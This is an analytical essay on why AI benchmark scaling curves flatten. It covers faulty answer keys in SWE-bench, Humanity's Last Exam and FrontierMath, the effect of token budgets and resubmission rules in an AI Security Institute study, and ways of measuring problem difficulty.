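Hyrax attributes a noise ceiling of about 70% to OpenAI, which is what remains after subtracting the broken tasks. OpenAI's post gives the share of broken tasks but no ceiling, and 70% can't be a strict limit because models had already scored 80.3%. Leaving aside the tasks with overly lenient tests, about 25% of the benchmark is broken by the engineers' count and 23% by the other count. A solver who did correct work but could not guess the unstated requirements would therefore score about 75% to 77%.

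Models could exceed that level if they guessed well or had seen the original fix. That fix contains the unstated details that an overly strict test checks for, so a model that copies it passes tests that a correct independent solution fails. Leaks therefore offset some of the effect of faulty tests on the score, although neither effect reflects ability. Cursor's results fit this explanation. Scores were 87.1% when the fixes were available and 73.0%, just below the estimated ceiling, when they were not.

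McFadyen and colleagues found that nearly doubling the token limit barely raised the score on SWE-Bench Pro. This may also be because the model had already solved most of the valid tasks, in which case its score would level off even if extra compute still helped it on harder software work.

### Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used human experts and AI to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It concluded that published research contradicts the answers to about 29% of them. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully verify the answer.

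The exam's makers had offered rewards for finding errors, but Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind it, ended that programme in March 2025, about four months before FutureHouse published its audit. The makers then ran their own check on a subset of health-related questions and found that experts disagreed with the listed answer in 18% of cases, compared with FutureHouse's 29%. If one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, the makers' figure would rise to 25%, so some of the gap depends on how much disagreement counts as an error.

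Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among those ranked on the exam, conducted a larger audit. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions with outside experts, AI models and a final panel of their own specialists. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which does not affect scores, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers.

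One faulty question was about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts tokens and another accepts or rejects them. It asked what share of the drafted tokens would be accepted if the two models were identical. The answer key gave less than 100%, on the grounds that hardware introduces small numerical differences. In theory the answer is exactly 100%, so a model that reasoned correctly from the definition was marked wrong.

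Zhai and colleagues then tested several leading models on the old and new versions of the text-only questions. On questions where they had corrected the problem or the answer, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, and the other models gained 30 to 40 points. Over all the text-only questions, GPT-5.2 gained about 10 points. These two gains imply that about 26% of the text-only questions had a corrected problem or answer, and most other models' results imply nearly the same share.

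If a correct solver missed all of those under the old key, the noise ceiling would be about 74%. The real ceiling is probably somewhat higher, since models matched the old key on 8% to 20% of the corrected questions, though some of the 689 uncertain questions may lower it. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% with tools in September 2026. If that test used the old key, this estimate leaves room for perhaps ten more points, instead of 35. Errors in the key are therefore a likely reason why three successive Claude models scored within 1.4 points of each other.

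In the audit, Zhai and colleagues used AI models to find suspicious questions and propose repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but any tendency to defer to the models would raise scores on the revised version. This is unlikely to account for most of the gain, because FutureHouse separately found problems with about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions. The corrections did not change the order of the seven models, so the old key was more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how much room they had left to improve.

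### FrontierMath

Reviewers found errors in a larger share of FrontierMath's problems than of either coding benchmark's tasks, even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version appeared a month later. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

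Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. All models scored higher on the corrected version, and their order stayed similar, as it had on Humanity's Last Exam. Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. Scores that high would have been very unlikely on the original version, which had errors in 42% of its problems, so part of the apparent headroom before June came from those errors.

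An earlier correction shows that faulty problems can lower some models' scores more than others'. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that two of the 48 private Tier 4 problems were found to be faulty in January 2026. On one, the grader had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at three effort settings. The other had an error in its problem statement, so Epoch AI corrected it and retested every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved the corrected problem.

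A faulty answer key lowers a model's score only if the model can find the right answer, so these two faults did not affect weaker models that could not solve the problems. On a scaling curve, such faults therefore mainly lower scores at the largest compute budgets, where a model solves problems that it could not solve with less compute. With only 48 problems in the set, the two faults could lower a score by about 4 points, as much as many of the gains that evaluators hope to measure.

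### Why errors gather among the unsolved problems

Suppose 5% of a benchmark's problems have keys that reject every correct answer. If models fail a fraction *f* of the valid problems, the faulty ones make up

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95f}$$

of all the failures. When models fail half of the valid problems, that is about 10%. When they fail a fifth, it is 21%, and when they fail only 5%, it is 51%. The number of faulty keys stays the same throughout, but the valid problems around them disappear as models learn to solve them.

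SWE-bench Verified follows this pattern. OpenAI found faulty tests in about 16% of the benchmark, but in at least 59% of the tasks that models often failed. In an extreme case, the only GSM8K problem left unsolved in Brown and colleagues' study had a wrong official answer.

Some test builders also select for errors without meaning to. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) accepted a question for human review only if leading models had failed it. Of about 70,000 attempted submissions, some 13,000 passed this filter. If 5% of the 70,000 had wrong answer keys and the models failed all of them, 3,500 of the 13,000 would be faulty, or 27%. Human reviewers then had only a few minutes per question to find any such errors.

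The filter makes sense for building a hard test, because questions that models already answer correctly would add no room to measure improvement. But it leaves the answer key least reliable on the hardest questions, where the largest compute budgets should have their effect.

When a benchmark contains faulty problems, counting its unsolved problems overstates how many valid hard ones are left, so the shortage is worse than it looks. Repairing faulty problems can relieve some of that shortage. Epoch AI repaired 135 FrontierMath problems and had to discard only 12.

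### What can be done about it

Keeping problems private prevents most leaks through training data, but Akhtar and colleagues found that the few private tests they studied had saturated about as often as public ones. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Outsiders could not check FrontierMath's private problems, which had been in use for more than a year before Epoch AI reviewed and corrected them. Humanity's Last Exam also has a private set, but anyone could check its public questions, and FutureHouse reported errors in them within months of the exam's release.

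Fresh problems avoid that trade-off for a while. Ganhotra cites LiveCodeBench, which lists programming problems with their publication dates so that evaluators can use only those published after a model finished training. Epoch AI plans something similar for FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 mathematics problems that had no known solution in August 2026. Models taking the test have no internet access and use a stored collection of papers. When solutions begin to enter training data, Epoch AI can drop the problems solved before a model's cutoff date and compare all models on the rest. However, each removal shrinks a set that is already small for comparing budgets.

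An evaluator can test for memorisation by changing the numbers in a mathematics problem so that a memorised answer is wrong, then seeing whether the model's score falls. A large fall suggests memorisation, but the new numbers may also make the problem harder, which is the same ambiguity as in the AIME comparison. The method works best where a program can calculate the new answer exactly, as in the route-planning and logic puzzles that Balachandran and colleagues generated at set levels of difficulty. A person who rewrites a research-level problem by hand could easily introduce an error.

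None of these methods corrects a faulty answer key. Reviewers can find errors with the least effort by checking the problems that every model fails. At the rate OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, about six in ten frequently failed tasks would be faulty.

Models can narrow the search further when they agree with one another and disagree with the key. Yue and Vance, of the University of Colorado Boulder, compared 12 models' answers to 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. They identified 69 disputed questions, and the key was wrong in 63, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). The method produced few false alarms and takes very little human work, but it depends on models being good enough to agree on the right answer. On the hardest problems in a new benchmark, they may all give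 different answers or share the same mistake.

Auditing only the problems that models failed also introduces a bias. Auditors will correct keys that reject good answers but miss tests that accept bad ones, so their corrections can only raise scores. That would be a substantial omission in SWE-Bench Pro, where the engineers considered lenient tests the main fault in 9.4% of tasks. A fair audit should include a random sample of the problems that models solved.

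Auditors also need to publish which problems they found faulty. Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for releasing its overall findings on the two SWE-bench tests without the labels for individual tasks, and proposes that every leaderboard publish a record of its audits and leak checks, along with a second score on any cleaner subset. With the labels for SWE-Bench Pro, other researchers could recompute existing scaling curves on the roughly 510 tasks that OpenAI did not consider broken, without rerunning any models. If a flat curve rises once the broken tasks are removed, at least some of the benefit of extra compute was hidden by errors in the answer key.

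## How compute budgets and test rules change the result

A curve can also be flat because of the evaluation's protocol, which sets the budget, tools, number of attempts, feedback and scoring. McFadyen and colleagues tested this rival explanation directly in a June 2026 study.

### What the AI Security Institute tested

The main experiment tested three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues added AISI's existing results on two sets of hacking tasks, with ten models on one and five on the other, bringing the total to 12 models.

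| Benchmark | Tasks | Token limit per run |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work on a computer's command line) | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 10 million |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 5 million |
| Capture-the-flag (self-contained hacking tasks) | 71 | 50 million |
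| The Last Ones (simulated network attack) | 1 | 100 million |

No model can fit millions of tokens in its context at once, so whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older part with a summary written by the model. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. With feedback, it received a right-or-wrong result for each answer, and the run ended at the first correct one. Without feedback, it received the same neutral acknowledgement every time. A second model ended the run if three answers in a row were equivalent.

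Each model attempted every task five times under each feedback condition, except the hacking tasks, which it attempted only with feedback. A run counted as successful if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later changed its answer.

### Where larger budgets helped

The table compares the score at the usual published budget with the score at the study's limit, averaged over the six models and both kinds of feedback. The last column shows each gain divided by the increase in budget, measured on a logarithmic scale.

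| Benchmark | Usual budget | Study's limit | Increase | Gain in points, with spread | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
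| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench showed little raw gain, but its budget rose by only 40%. Per tenfold increase in budget, its curve was steeper than that of Humanity's Last Exam. For the two software tests, McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate the usual budget from time and turn limits, and they used the top of a wide range. The bottom of the range for SWE-Bench Pro was 473,000 tokens. In its summary of the work, AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the software tests by about 25%. The small gains on these tests therefore apply only to evaluators who already allow very long runs.

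The FrontierMath result is the least certain of the large gains. The study used 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is less than one and a half problems. The problems are also public, and McFadyen and colleagues warn that newer models may have trained on them. The evidence from Humanity's Last Exam is firmer because the study used 100 of its questions, although some models gained much more than others.

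### What counted as a plateau

McFadyen and colleagues judged whether a curve was still rising by looking at the second half of the budget. If *y(B)* is the score at the limit *B*, the slope there is

$$g=\frac{y(B)-y(B/2)}{\log_{10}2}.$$

A curve counted as having levelled off if *g* was below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points per doubling.

The threshold between a plateau and growth is very fine for tests of this size. A model made 500 runs at 100 tasks under one kind of feedback, so one solution in the second half of the budget gives a slope of 0.7 and counts as a plateau, while two give 1.3 and count as growth. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs, one late solution gives a slope of 5.5. The labels are therefore most useful when all the models get the same one.

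All six models tested on Terminal-Bench and all ten tested on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at the limit, while all six tested on HealthBench had levelled off before 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the results varied roughly with model age, and the two oldest models levelled off earlier than most of the newer ones.

A higher limit can help only if runs last long enough to reach it. Without feedback, 92% to 100% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench ended because the model kept giving the same answer. Terminal-Bench was the only benchmark where many runs, about a third, used up their tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro with feedback, 0.3% of runs did. The flat curve for SWE-Bench Pro is therefore weak evidence of what the models could have done with more tokens, because they had stopped producing new answers. The broken tests that OpenAI later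 found may be part of the reason.

### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model can score higher by solving new tasks, solving the same tasks with fewer tokens, or solving them more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues called these reach, efficiency and reliability. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two runs solved it. They measured efficiency by the number of output tokens needed for a solution, and reliability by the share of runs that succeeded on tasks within reach.

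The table shows the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest for a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach | Tokens per solution | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | No clear change | +61 points |
| Capture-the-flag | +49 points | 75% fewer | +22 points |
| Terminal-Bench | +25 points | 33% fewer | +15 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | No clear change | +22 points |
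| HealthBench | +10 points | 49% fewer | No clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 points | 19% fewer | +10 points |

If newer models had only become more efficient, their curves would shift to the left, and an evaluator could measure progress at any budget where the curves are still rising. But newer models can also solve tasks that earlier models could not, and some of these tasks take many tokens. An evaluation with a low token limit can therefore understate how much newer models have improved.

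Reach and reliability partly overlap, though. If an older model solves a task in 10% of runs and a newer one solves it in 50%, the chance that at least two of five runs succeed rises from 8% to 81%. The task would probably count as newly within reach, even though the older model could already solve it occasionally.

### More answers and fresh starts

The number of answers a model may submit often mattered more than the token limit. The next table shows the gain from the first answer to the best result after resubmission. It also compares one long run with ten short runs that have the same total number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeds.

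| Benchmark | Gain from resubmitting | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 14.2 points | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 points | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| Terminal-Bench | 10.4 points | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 6.4 points | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
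| SWE-Bench Pro | 14.4 points | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmitting added 14 points, while nearly doubling the token limit added 0.3. On HealthBench, scores stayed flat as tokens increased within a single run, but fresh starts added 28 points. HealthBench gives partial credit, so for this comparison McFadyen and colleagues counted a score of at least 0.38, the median, as a success. Someone who had only extended the single run would have concluded that more compute could not help the models.

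These scores are generous because they credit the best answer in a run or group of runs, which a user could pick out only with a perfect checker. When McFadyen and colleagues scored the first or last answer instead, results fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. The drop was especially large on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

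Feedback on correctness also raises scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. A programmer can often get this feedback by running tests, but someone with an unanswered expert question has no one to tell them whether an answer is right.

Newer models gained less from fresh starts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. These models can apparently use a long run well, and a tenth of the tokens is too little for some problems.

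Even strong agents seem to reach a point where starting again is better. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens per session on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes as tightly as possible. They compared results with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a rating gap *d* corresponds to odds of 10^(*d*/400) to 1. If all attempts are independent and equally good on average, the best of *n* beats the best of *m* with odds of *n* to *m*. The gap is therefore

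$$d=400\log_{10}(n/m),$$

so fresh starts gain exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in compute, whatever the task.

Several agents gained faster than that at first, but at the largest budgets the rate for all four had fallen below 400 on the pooled problems. On one packing problem, Liu and colleagues used the crossing point to divide 100 million tokens among three sessions. The three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short ones by 355, which means they won about 82% and 89% of comparisons. This result comes from a single problem, though Liu and colleagues report a similar advantage on a set of machine-learning tasks.

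The slowdown matters for the scarcity argument because the agents levelled off while hard problems remained. The problems have no known best solution. In programming contests from the same set of benchmarks, the strongest human contestants kept improving for days and overtook the agents, so better solutions were clearly available.

### Too little work, or work that no longer helps

Becker argues that many benchmarks give models too little labour. Labour is "adequate", in Becker's sense, when a model can use tokens until its performance levels off or, if cost matters, until the run has cost more than a person's work on the same task. On WeirdML, a set of 19 machine-learning problems, a run costs a few dollars at most, while the benchmark's author estimates that a person would need several hours, worth hundreds of dollars. On PaperBench, which tests the ability to reproduce research papers,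 human experts scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long.

Models sometimes stop before using their full budget. PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours to improve a small language model by further training, but several agents stopped after two to four hours on average. Longer runs correlated with higher scores, which might be because the extra hours helped or because better agents tend to work longer.

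In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents doing the same kind of work made about 90% of their gains in the first half of their token use when the goal was to raise a model's score on school-level mathematics problems. The last 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder goals, the agents used the extra tokens to refine their initial strategy, even when the task needed a different one. A larger token budget probably would not have helped them much, but an instruction to start again with another plan might have.

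Recorded scores can also miss progress that a model makes before it submits an answer. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about the economics of AI, examined a chart of METR's time horizons against spending. Every agent's curve eventually flattened, but some jumped at the end because the models didn't submit their answers until then. Those models must have been making progress while their curves were flat.

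The RE-Bench curves that kept rising plot the best result from a growing number of attempts. According to Becker's post, a single attempt usually levels off. More labour helped on RE-Bench partly because the agent could see its score and keep the best attempt.

### A token cap kept for lack of hard tasks

So far the low budgets have mostly been due to habit or cost, but AISI kept its cap of 2.5 million tokens on hacking tasks because, without it, recent models failed too rarely for AISI to estimate a time horizon. These May 2026 estimates used an 80% horizon, the length of task a model completes four times out of five.

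GPT-5.5's results show how close the suite was to running out of hard tasks. Under the token cap, the model solved five of the six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. When AISI removed the cap, the model solved the sixth every time as well. The cap made results comparable with those of older models, but partly by causing failures that more tokens would have prevented.

A token cap affects long tasks most. AISI compared the human time for 289 software and hacking tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each one. Token use rose roughly in proportion to human time, or somewhat more slowly, with a lot of variation. An hour-long task typically took millions of tokens, so a limit of 2.5 million is near the point where agents can no longer finish many tasks of that length. But Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest hacking tasks within that limit.

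AISI later estimated horizons at several token budgets. At the frontier, the 80% horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, enough to shorten a doubling time from five months to about three.

Horizons become incalculable without the cap, but AISI could give a figure for 50 million tokens because the later work used a penalised fit, which discourages extreme estimates when there are few failures. The longest task that AISI reported in May was 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size at the largest budgets depends partly on the penalty because the suite has too few tasks that the best models fail.

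Longer tasks let evaluators raise the compute budget again. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released up to February 2026 on two simulated network attacks and found that performance rose steadily with compute, with no plateau. But by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed one attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10, so these tasks were also approaching saturation.

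### Brown's proposal and the alternatives

OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wants evaluators to stop publishing one number per model. In a talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026, he proposed plotting performance against compute and revising safety frameworks to allow for users with large budgets.

In an interview for No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), Brown gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was only a few points ahead of GPT-5.4 on some benchmarks. People at first doubted that it was much better, but at maximum settings GPT-5.4 thought for much longer. Suppose the old model scores 60% with 10 million tokens, the new one scores 62% with 1 million, and each gains 10 points from a tenfold increase. A table of best scores would show a 2-point improvement, but the gap at equal compute would be 12 points. Brown was defending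 his own company's product, but the arithmetic applies to any model.

The same omission can also make a model look better than it is. Brown points out that a developer can run a model five times, pick the best answer and report a higher score without having a better model. Readers often cannot check whether this happened. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources of benchmark results and found that 42 gave no token limit and 28 did not say how many answers a model could submit.

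Brown argues that evaluators cannot avoid choosing a compute budget by running every model until its score levels off, because the best models can now work productively for weeks on some benchmarks. Evaluators can instead choose from several measures, and a shortage of hard problems affects each one differently.

| Measure | Main weakness | Effect of too few hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed budget | Ignores what happens at other budgets | Strong models bunch together at large budgets |
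| Score at the plateau | The plateau may be too expensive to reach | The end of the test looks like the model's limit |
| Compute needed for a fixed score | Gives no figure for a model that never reaches the score | Still works on easier problems, but misses gains on harder ones |
| Gain per tenfold increase in compute | Depends on which part of the curve the evaluator measures | Falls to zero as the model runs out of problems to solve |

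The compute needed to reach a fixed score is the most useful of these measures on a nearly saturated test, because a new model may score 90% with a tenth of the tokens an older one needed. But it mainly measures efficiency, and newer models in AISI's study improved more consistently in reach. METR's expenditure horizon compares agents with people who have the same amount to spend, so it suits open-ended tasks better than it suits tests with a maximum score.

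The gain per tenfold increase is easy to misread on a chart. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains that a straight line on a logarithmic axis means each further point takes exponentially more compute. At the average slope for Humanity's Last Exam, another 10 points would take about 39 times as many tokens.

Slopes can also mislead when extra compute makes a model worse. If one model loses 5 points after 1,000 extra tokens and another loses 5 points after 10,000, the second looks better because its slope is less negative, even though it wasted more tokens. *ARISE* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that tracks each problem separately. When the number of tokens doubles, a problem contributes 0.5 if it goes from wrong to right and −2 if it goes from right to wrong.

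The ARISE score can be negative even when accuracy rises. If doubling the tokens fixes 10% of answers and spoils 3%, accuracy rises by 7 points, but the ARISE score is slightly negative because each spoiled answer counts four times as much as a repaired one. Whether that weighting is appropriate depends on the use. The shortage of hard problems also limits ARISE. A problem that the model solves at the smallest budget can't raise the score, but it lowers the score if the model gets it wrong at a larger budget. A model that solves the whole test from the start can therefore score no higher than zero.

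### The cost of long runs and the hope of projecting them

Long runs on hacking tasks have been fairly cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and that every run cost less than $60. At that average, five runs at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. About 8% of the tasks were solved only between 10 million and 50 million tokens, so a limit of 10 million would have saved money but missed those solutions.

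Longer tasks cost far more. AISI mentions a model that used up to a billion tokens to rebuild a piece of software. If the $60 run used its full allowance, a billion tokens at the same price per token would cost $1,200, and five runs at each of 30 such tasks would cost $180,000. Timing people on such tasks costs even more, but evaluators pay for that once and pay for compute again with every new model.

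Evaluators can get more compute more easily than they can get more time. Brown told a conference panel in July that evaluating a model could eventually take longer than training it, according to The Information. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside safety testers face soaring compute costs, and some say they get far less time with models before release.

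Evaluators can save compute by stopping runs whose outcome looks certain. *EarlyEval* (2026) trained classifiers to predict success or failure from an agent's behaviour so far. On SWE-bench Verified, the classifiers stopped about 35% of runs early, saved about 30% of tokens and changed each agent's score by 1.1 points on average. That may be good enough for ranking agents, but it is less suitable for measuring the end of a scaling curve, where the whole gain from a larger budget can be less than a point and late successes matter most.

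AISI and its partner, the security company Irregular, suggest choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of solutions. Cost per success is high at small budgets because few runs succeed, falls as more do, and rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone paying for solutions, but a safety tester who wants to know what a determined attacker could achieve would need a larger one.

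Brown also suggests measuring a model up to an affordable budget and projecting the rest of the curve. He said in June that there had been little research on this. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) has since tested a version of it on research agents, using the best score an agent had reached so far. Given the first 5% to 20% of a single run, no forecasting method did better than assuming the score would not change. Several runs at the same task were more informative, and language models could use them to judge which tasks still had room for improvement.

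That is harder than projecting an average over hundreds of runs, which is usually much smoother. But even a smooth average doesn't show whether the test has enough hard problems for larger numbers of attempts. On the test with four levels of difficulty described earlier, coverage rises from 43% at 100 attempts to 68% at 1,000. With attempts on a log scale, a straight line through those points predicts 93% at 10,000 attempts, close to the true 91%, and then an impossible 118% at 100,000. A projection needs an estimate of how many problems remain within reach at each level, and a test with too few hard problems can't provide one.

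### Telling a budget limit from a problem shortage

An evaluator can separate the two explanations by changing either the budget or the problem set while keeping the other fixed. If a larger budget produces new solutions on the same valid problems, the old budget was too small. If the curve is flat on the old problems but rises over the same budgets on a harder set, the old test had too few hard problems. The harder set should cover a range of difficulty so that the new curve does not stay near zero.

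Several checks make the result easier to interpret:

1. Remove faulty problems and count the valid ones that the model still fails. If almost none remain, a larger budget cannot raise the score much.
2. Look at how the failed runs ended. If many used up their tokens, raise the limit. If they stopped earlier, a higher limit alone will do little.
3. Spend the same total compute differently, for example on fresh starts or a second submission. If the score rises, the protocol was holding the model back.
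4. If none of this helps and valid problems remain, the model has probably reached a limit of its own, at least with the methods tried.

By this rule, the usual budget for Humanity's Last Exam was too small. So was the 10-million-token limit on Terminal-Bench, which cut off a third of the runs without feedback while every model was still improving. On HealthBench, the protocol seems to have been the constraint, since fresh starts helped and longer runs did not. SWE-Bench Pro fails the first check until someone reruns the analysis without the benchmark's broken tasks.

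On the hacking tasks, a budget of 2.5 million tokens limits what models can do, since they solve more tasks when it is raised. At 50 million tokens, the best models solve so many of the tasks that measuring how much further the gain goes would require longer or harder ones.

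## How problem difficulty is measured and what depends on it

Evaluators need harder problems than they have to extend a scaling curve, so they need a way to rank problems by difficulty. Difficulty calibration means placing problems on a difficulty scale and choosing how many to include at each level. Researchers use at least five scales, and a problem can be hard on one and easy on another.

| Scale | What it captures | Where it misleads |
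|---|---|---|
| Human error rate | How often a known group of people fail | Depends on who took the test and how long they had |
| Human completion time | The amount of work, in familiar units | People and models are slow at different things |
| Model success rate | Difficulty for the model under test | Changes with the model, budget and tools |
| Countable property, such as number of steps | Difficulty that the test builder can set in advance | Covers only one kind of problem |
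| Difficulty fitted jointly with model ability | Many tests and models on a single scale | Assumes one general ability and is least certain at the extremes |

### Scales based on people

On some tests, models struggle with the same problems as people. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people with several models on 160 problems that ask for the most likely explanation. The models' accuracy on each problem correlated with people's at 0.67. On problems that at least three-quarters of the models failed, people were right 48.7% of the time, which is about chance.

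Other studies found little or no agreement between human and model difficulty. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimated difficulty from models' results and found little or no correlation with human measures on most datasets. Some correlations were negative on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) treated 21 models as a class of students and also found a poor match with human difficulty, especially on the US medical licensing exam. Strong models may get nearly everything right on some of these tests, which would leave little variation to compare with people's but would not explain the negative correlations.

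Completion time can measure difficulty for tasks that nearly everyone could finish eventually, but how human hours translate into difficulty for a model varies greatly between kinds of work. METR's note on limits reports that models' time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because models perceive screens poorly. On a set of freelance software jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, a rough stand-in for an engineer's hours, did not correlate with a model's chance of success, and METR's author does not know why.

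The recorded time also depends on how it is calculated. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, and an ordinary average would be about 25% higher. People often fail for reasons unrelated to the task, and METR excludes their attempts. But if most people give up on a task after ten hours and one expert finishes it in four, the task is recorded as taking four hours. This probably makes some of the hardest tasks look shorter than they are.

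### Scales based on models and on the problems themselves

A model's own success rate on a problem is the most direct guide to whether extra compute will help it. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) estimated a Google model's success rate on each of 500 MATH problems, using 2,048 samples per problem, then sorted the problems into five equal groups by that rate. These groups predicted the benefit of test-time compute better than the dataset's own difficulty labels.

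Dividing problems into equal-sized groups by success rate does not separate difficulty levels well when a model solves most of the problems reliably. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solved 76.2% of MATH-500 problems more than 80% of the time. With five equal groups, those problems would fill the three easiest groups and most of the fourth. The paper therefore uses fixed thresholds, counting problems with success rates above 50% as easy and those below 10% as hard.

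A success rate also depends on the token limit. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes a planned test of a second model that the researchers abandoned because a limit of 6,144 tokens cut off 29% of the attempts. The attempts that finished were the shorter ones, so scoring only those would have misrepresented the model. A trial run on eight problems had not revealed the issue because only 3% of its attempts reached the limit. The researchers estimated that nearly all attempts would finish with a limit of about 41,000 tokens.

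Difficulty can be measured by a countable property of the problem, without testing people or models first. Balachandran and colleagues generated route-planning problems, in which the model must find the shortest route through a set of points, and raised the number of points from 6 to 13. Over that range, the number of possible round trips rises from 60 to about 240 million, so each added point does not increase difficulty by the same amount. The number of points also doesn't account for tools, since a short program can find the best route through 13 points almost instantly.

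A problem can even become easier as the quantity used to measure its difficulty increases. Balachandran and colleagues also used logic puzzles whose difficulty they set by the ratio of constraints to variables. For standard solving programs, random puzzles of this type are hardest at a ratio of about 4.3 and easier above or below it.

Item response theory avoids choosing a scale in advance by estimating difficulty and ability together. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies it to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index adds a slope α to the earlier formula, so the expected score of a model with capability *C* on a benchmark of difficulty *D* is

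$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}.$$

A benchmark's slope sets how quickly its score changes with model capability. Epoch AI fixes the capability scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of nearly equal ability. WeirdML, whose problems presumably vary more in difficulty, should remain informative over a wider range of capability.

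Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted an early version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They think it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them and the curve is nearly flat at low scores. A single number also can't show specialisation. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images.

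The index also depends on unsaturated benchmarks. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores, adjusted for guessing, fall between 10% and 90%. The best models now score above 90% on many well-known benchmarks.

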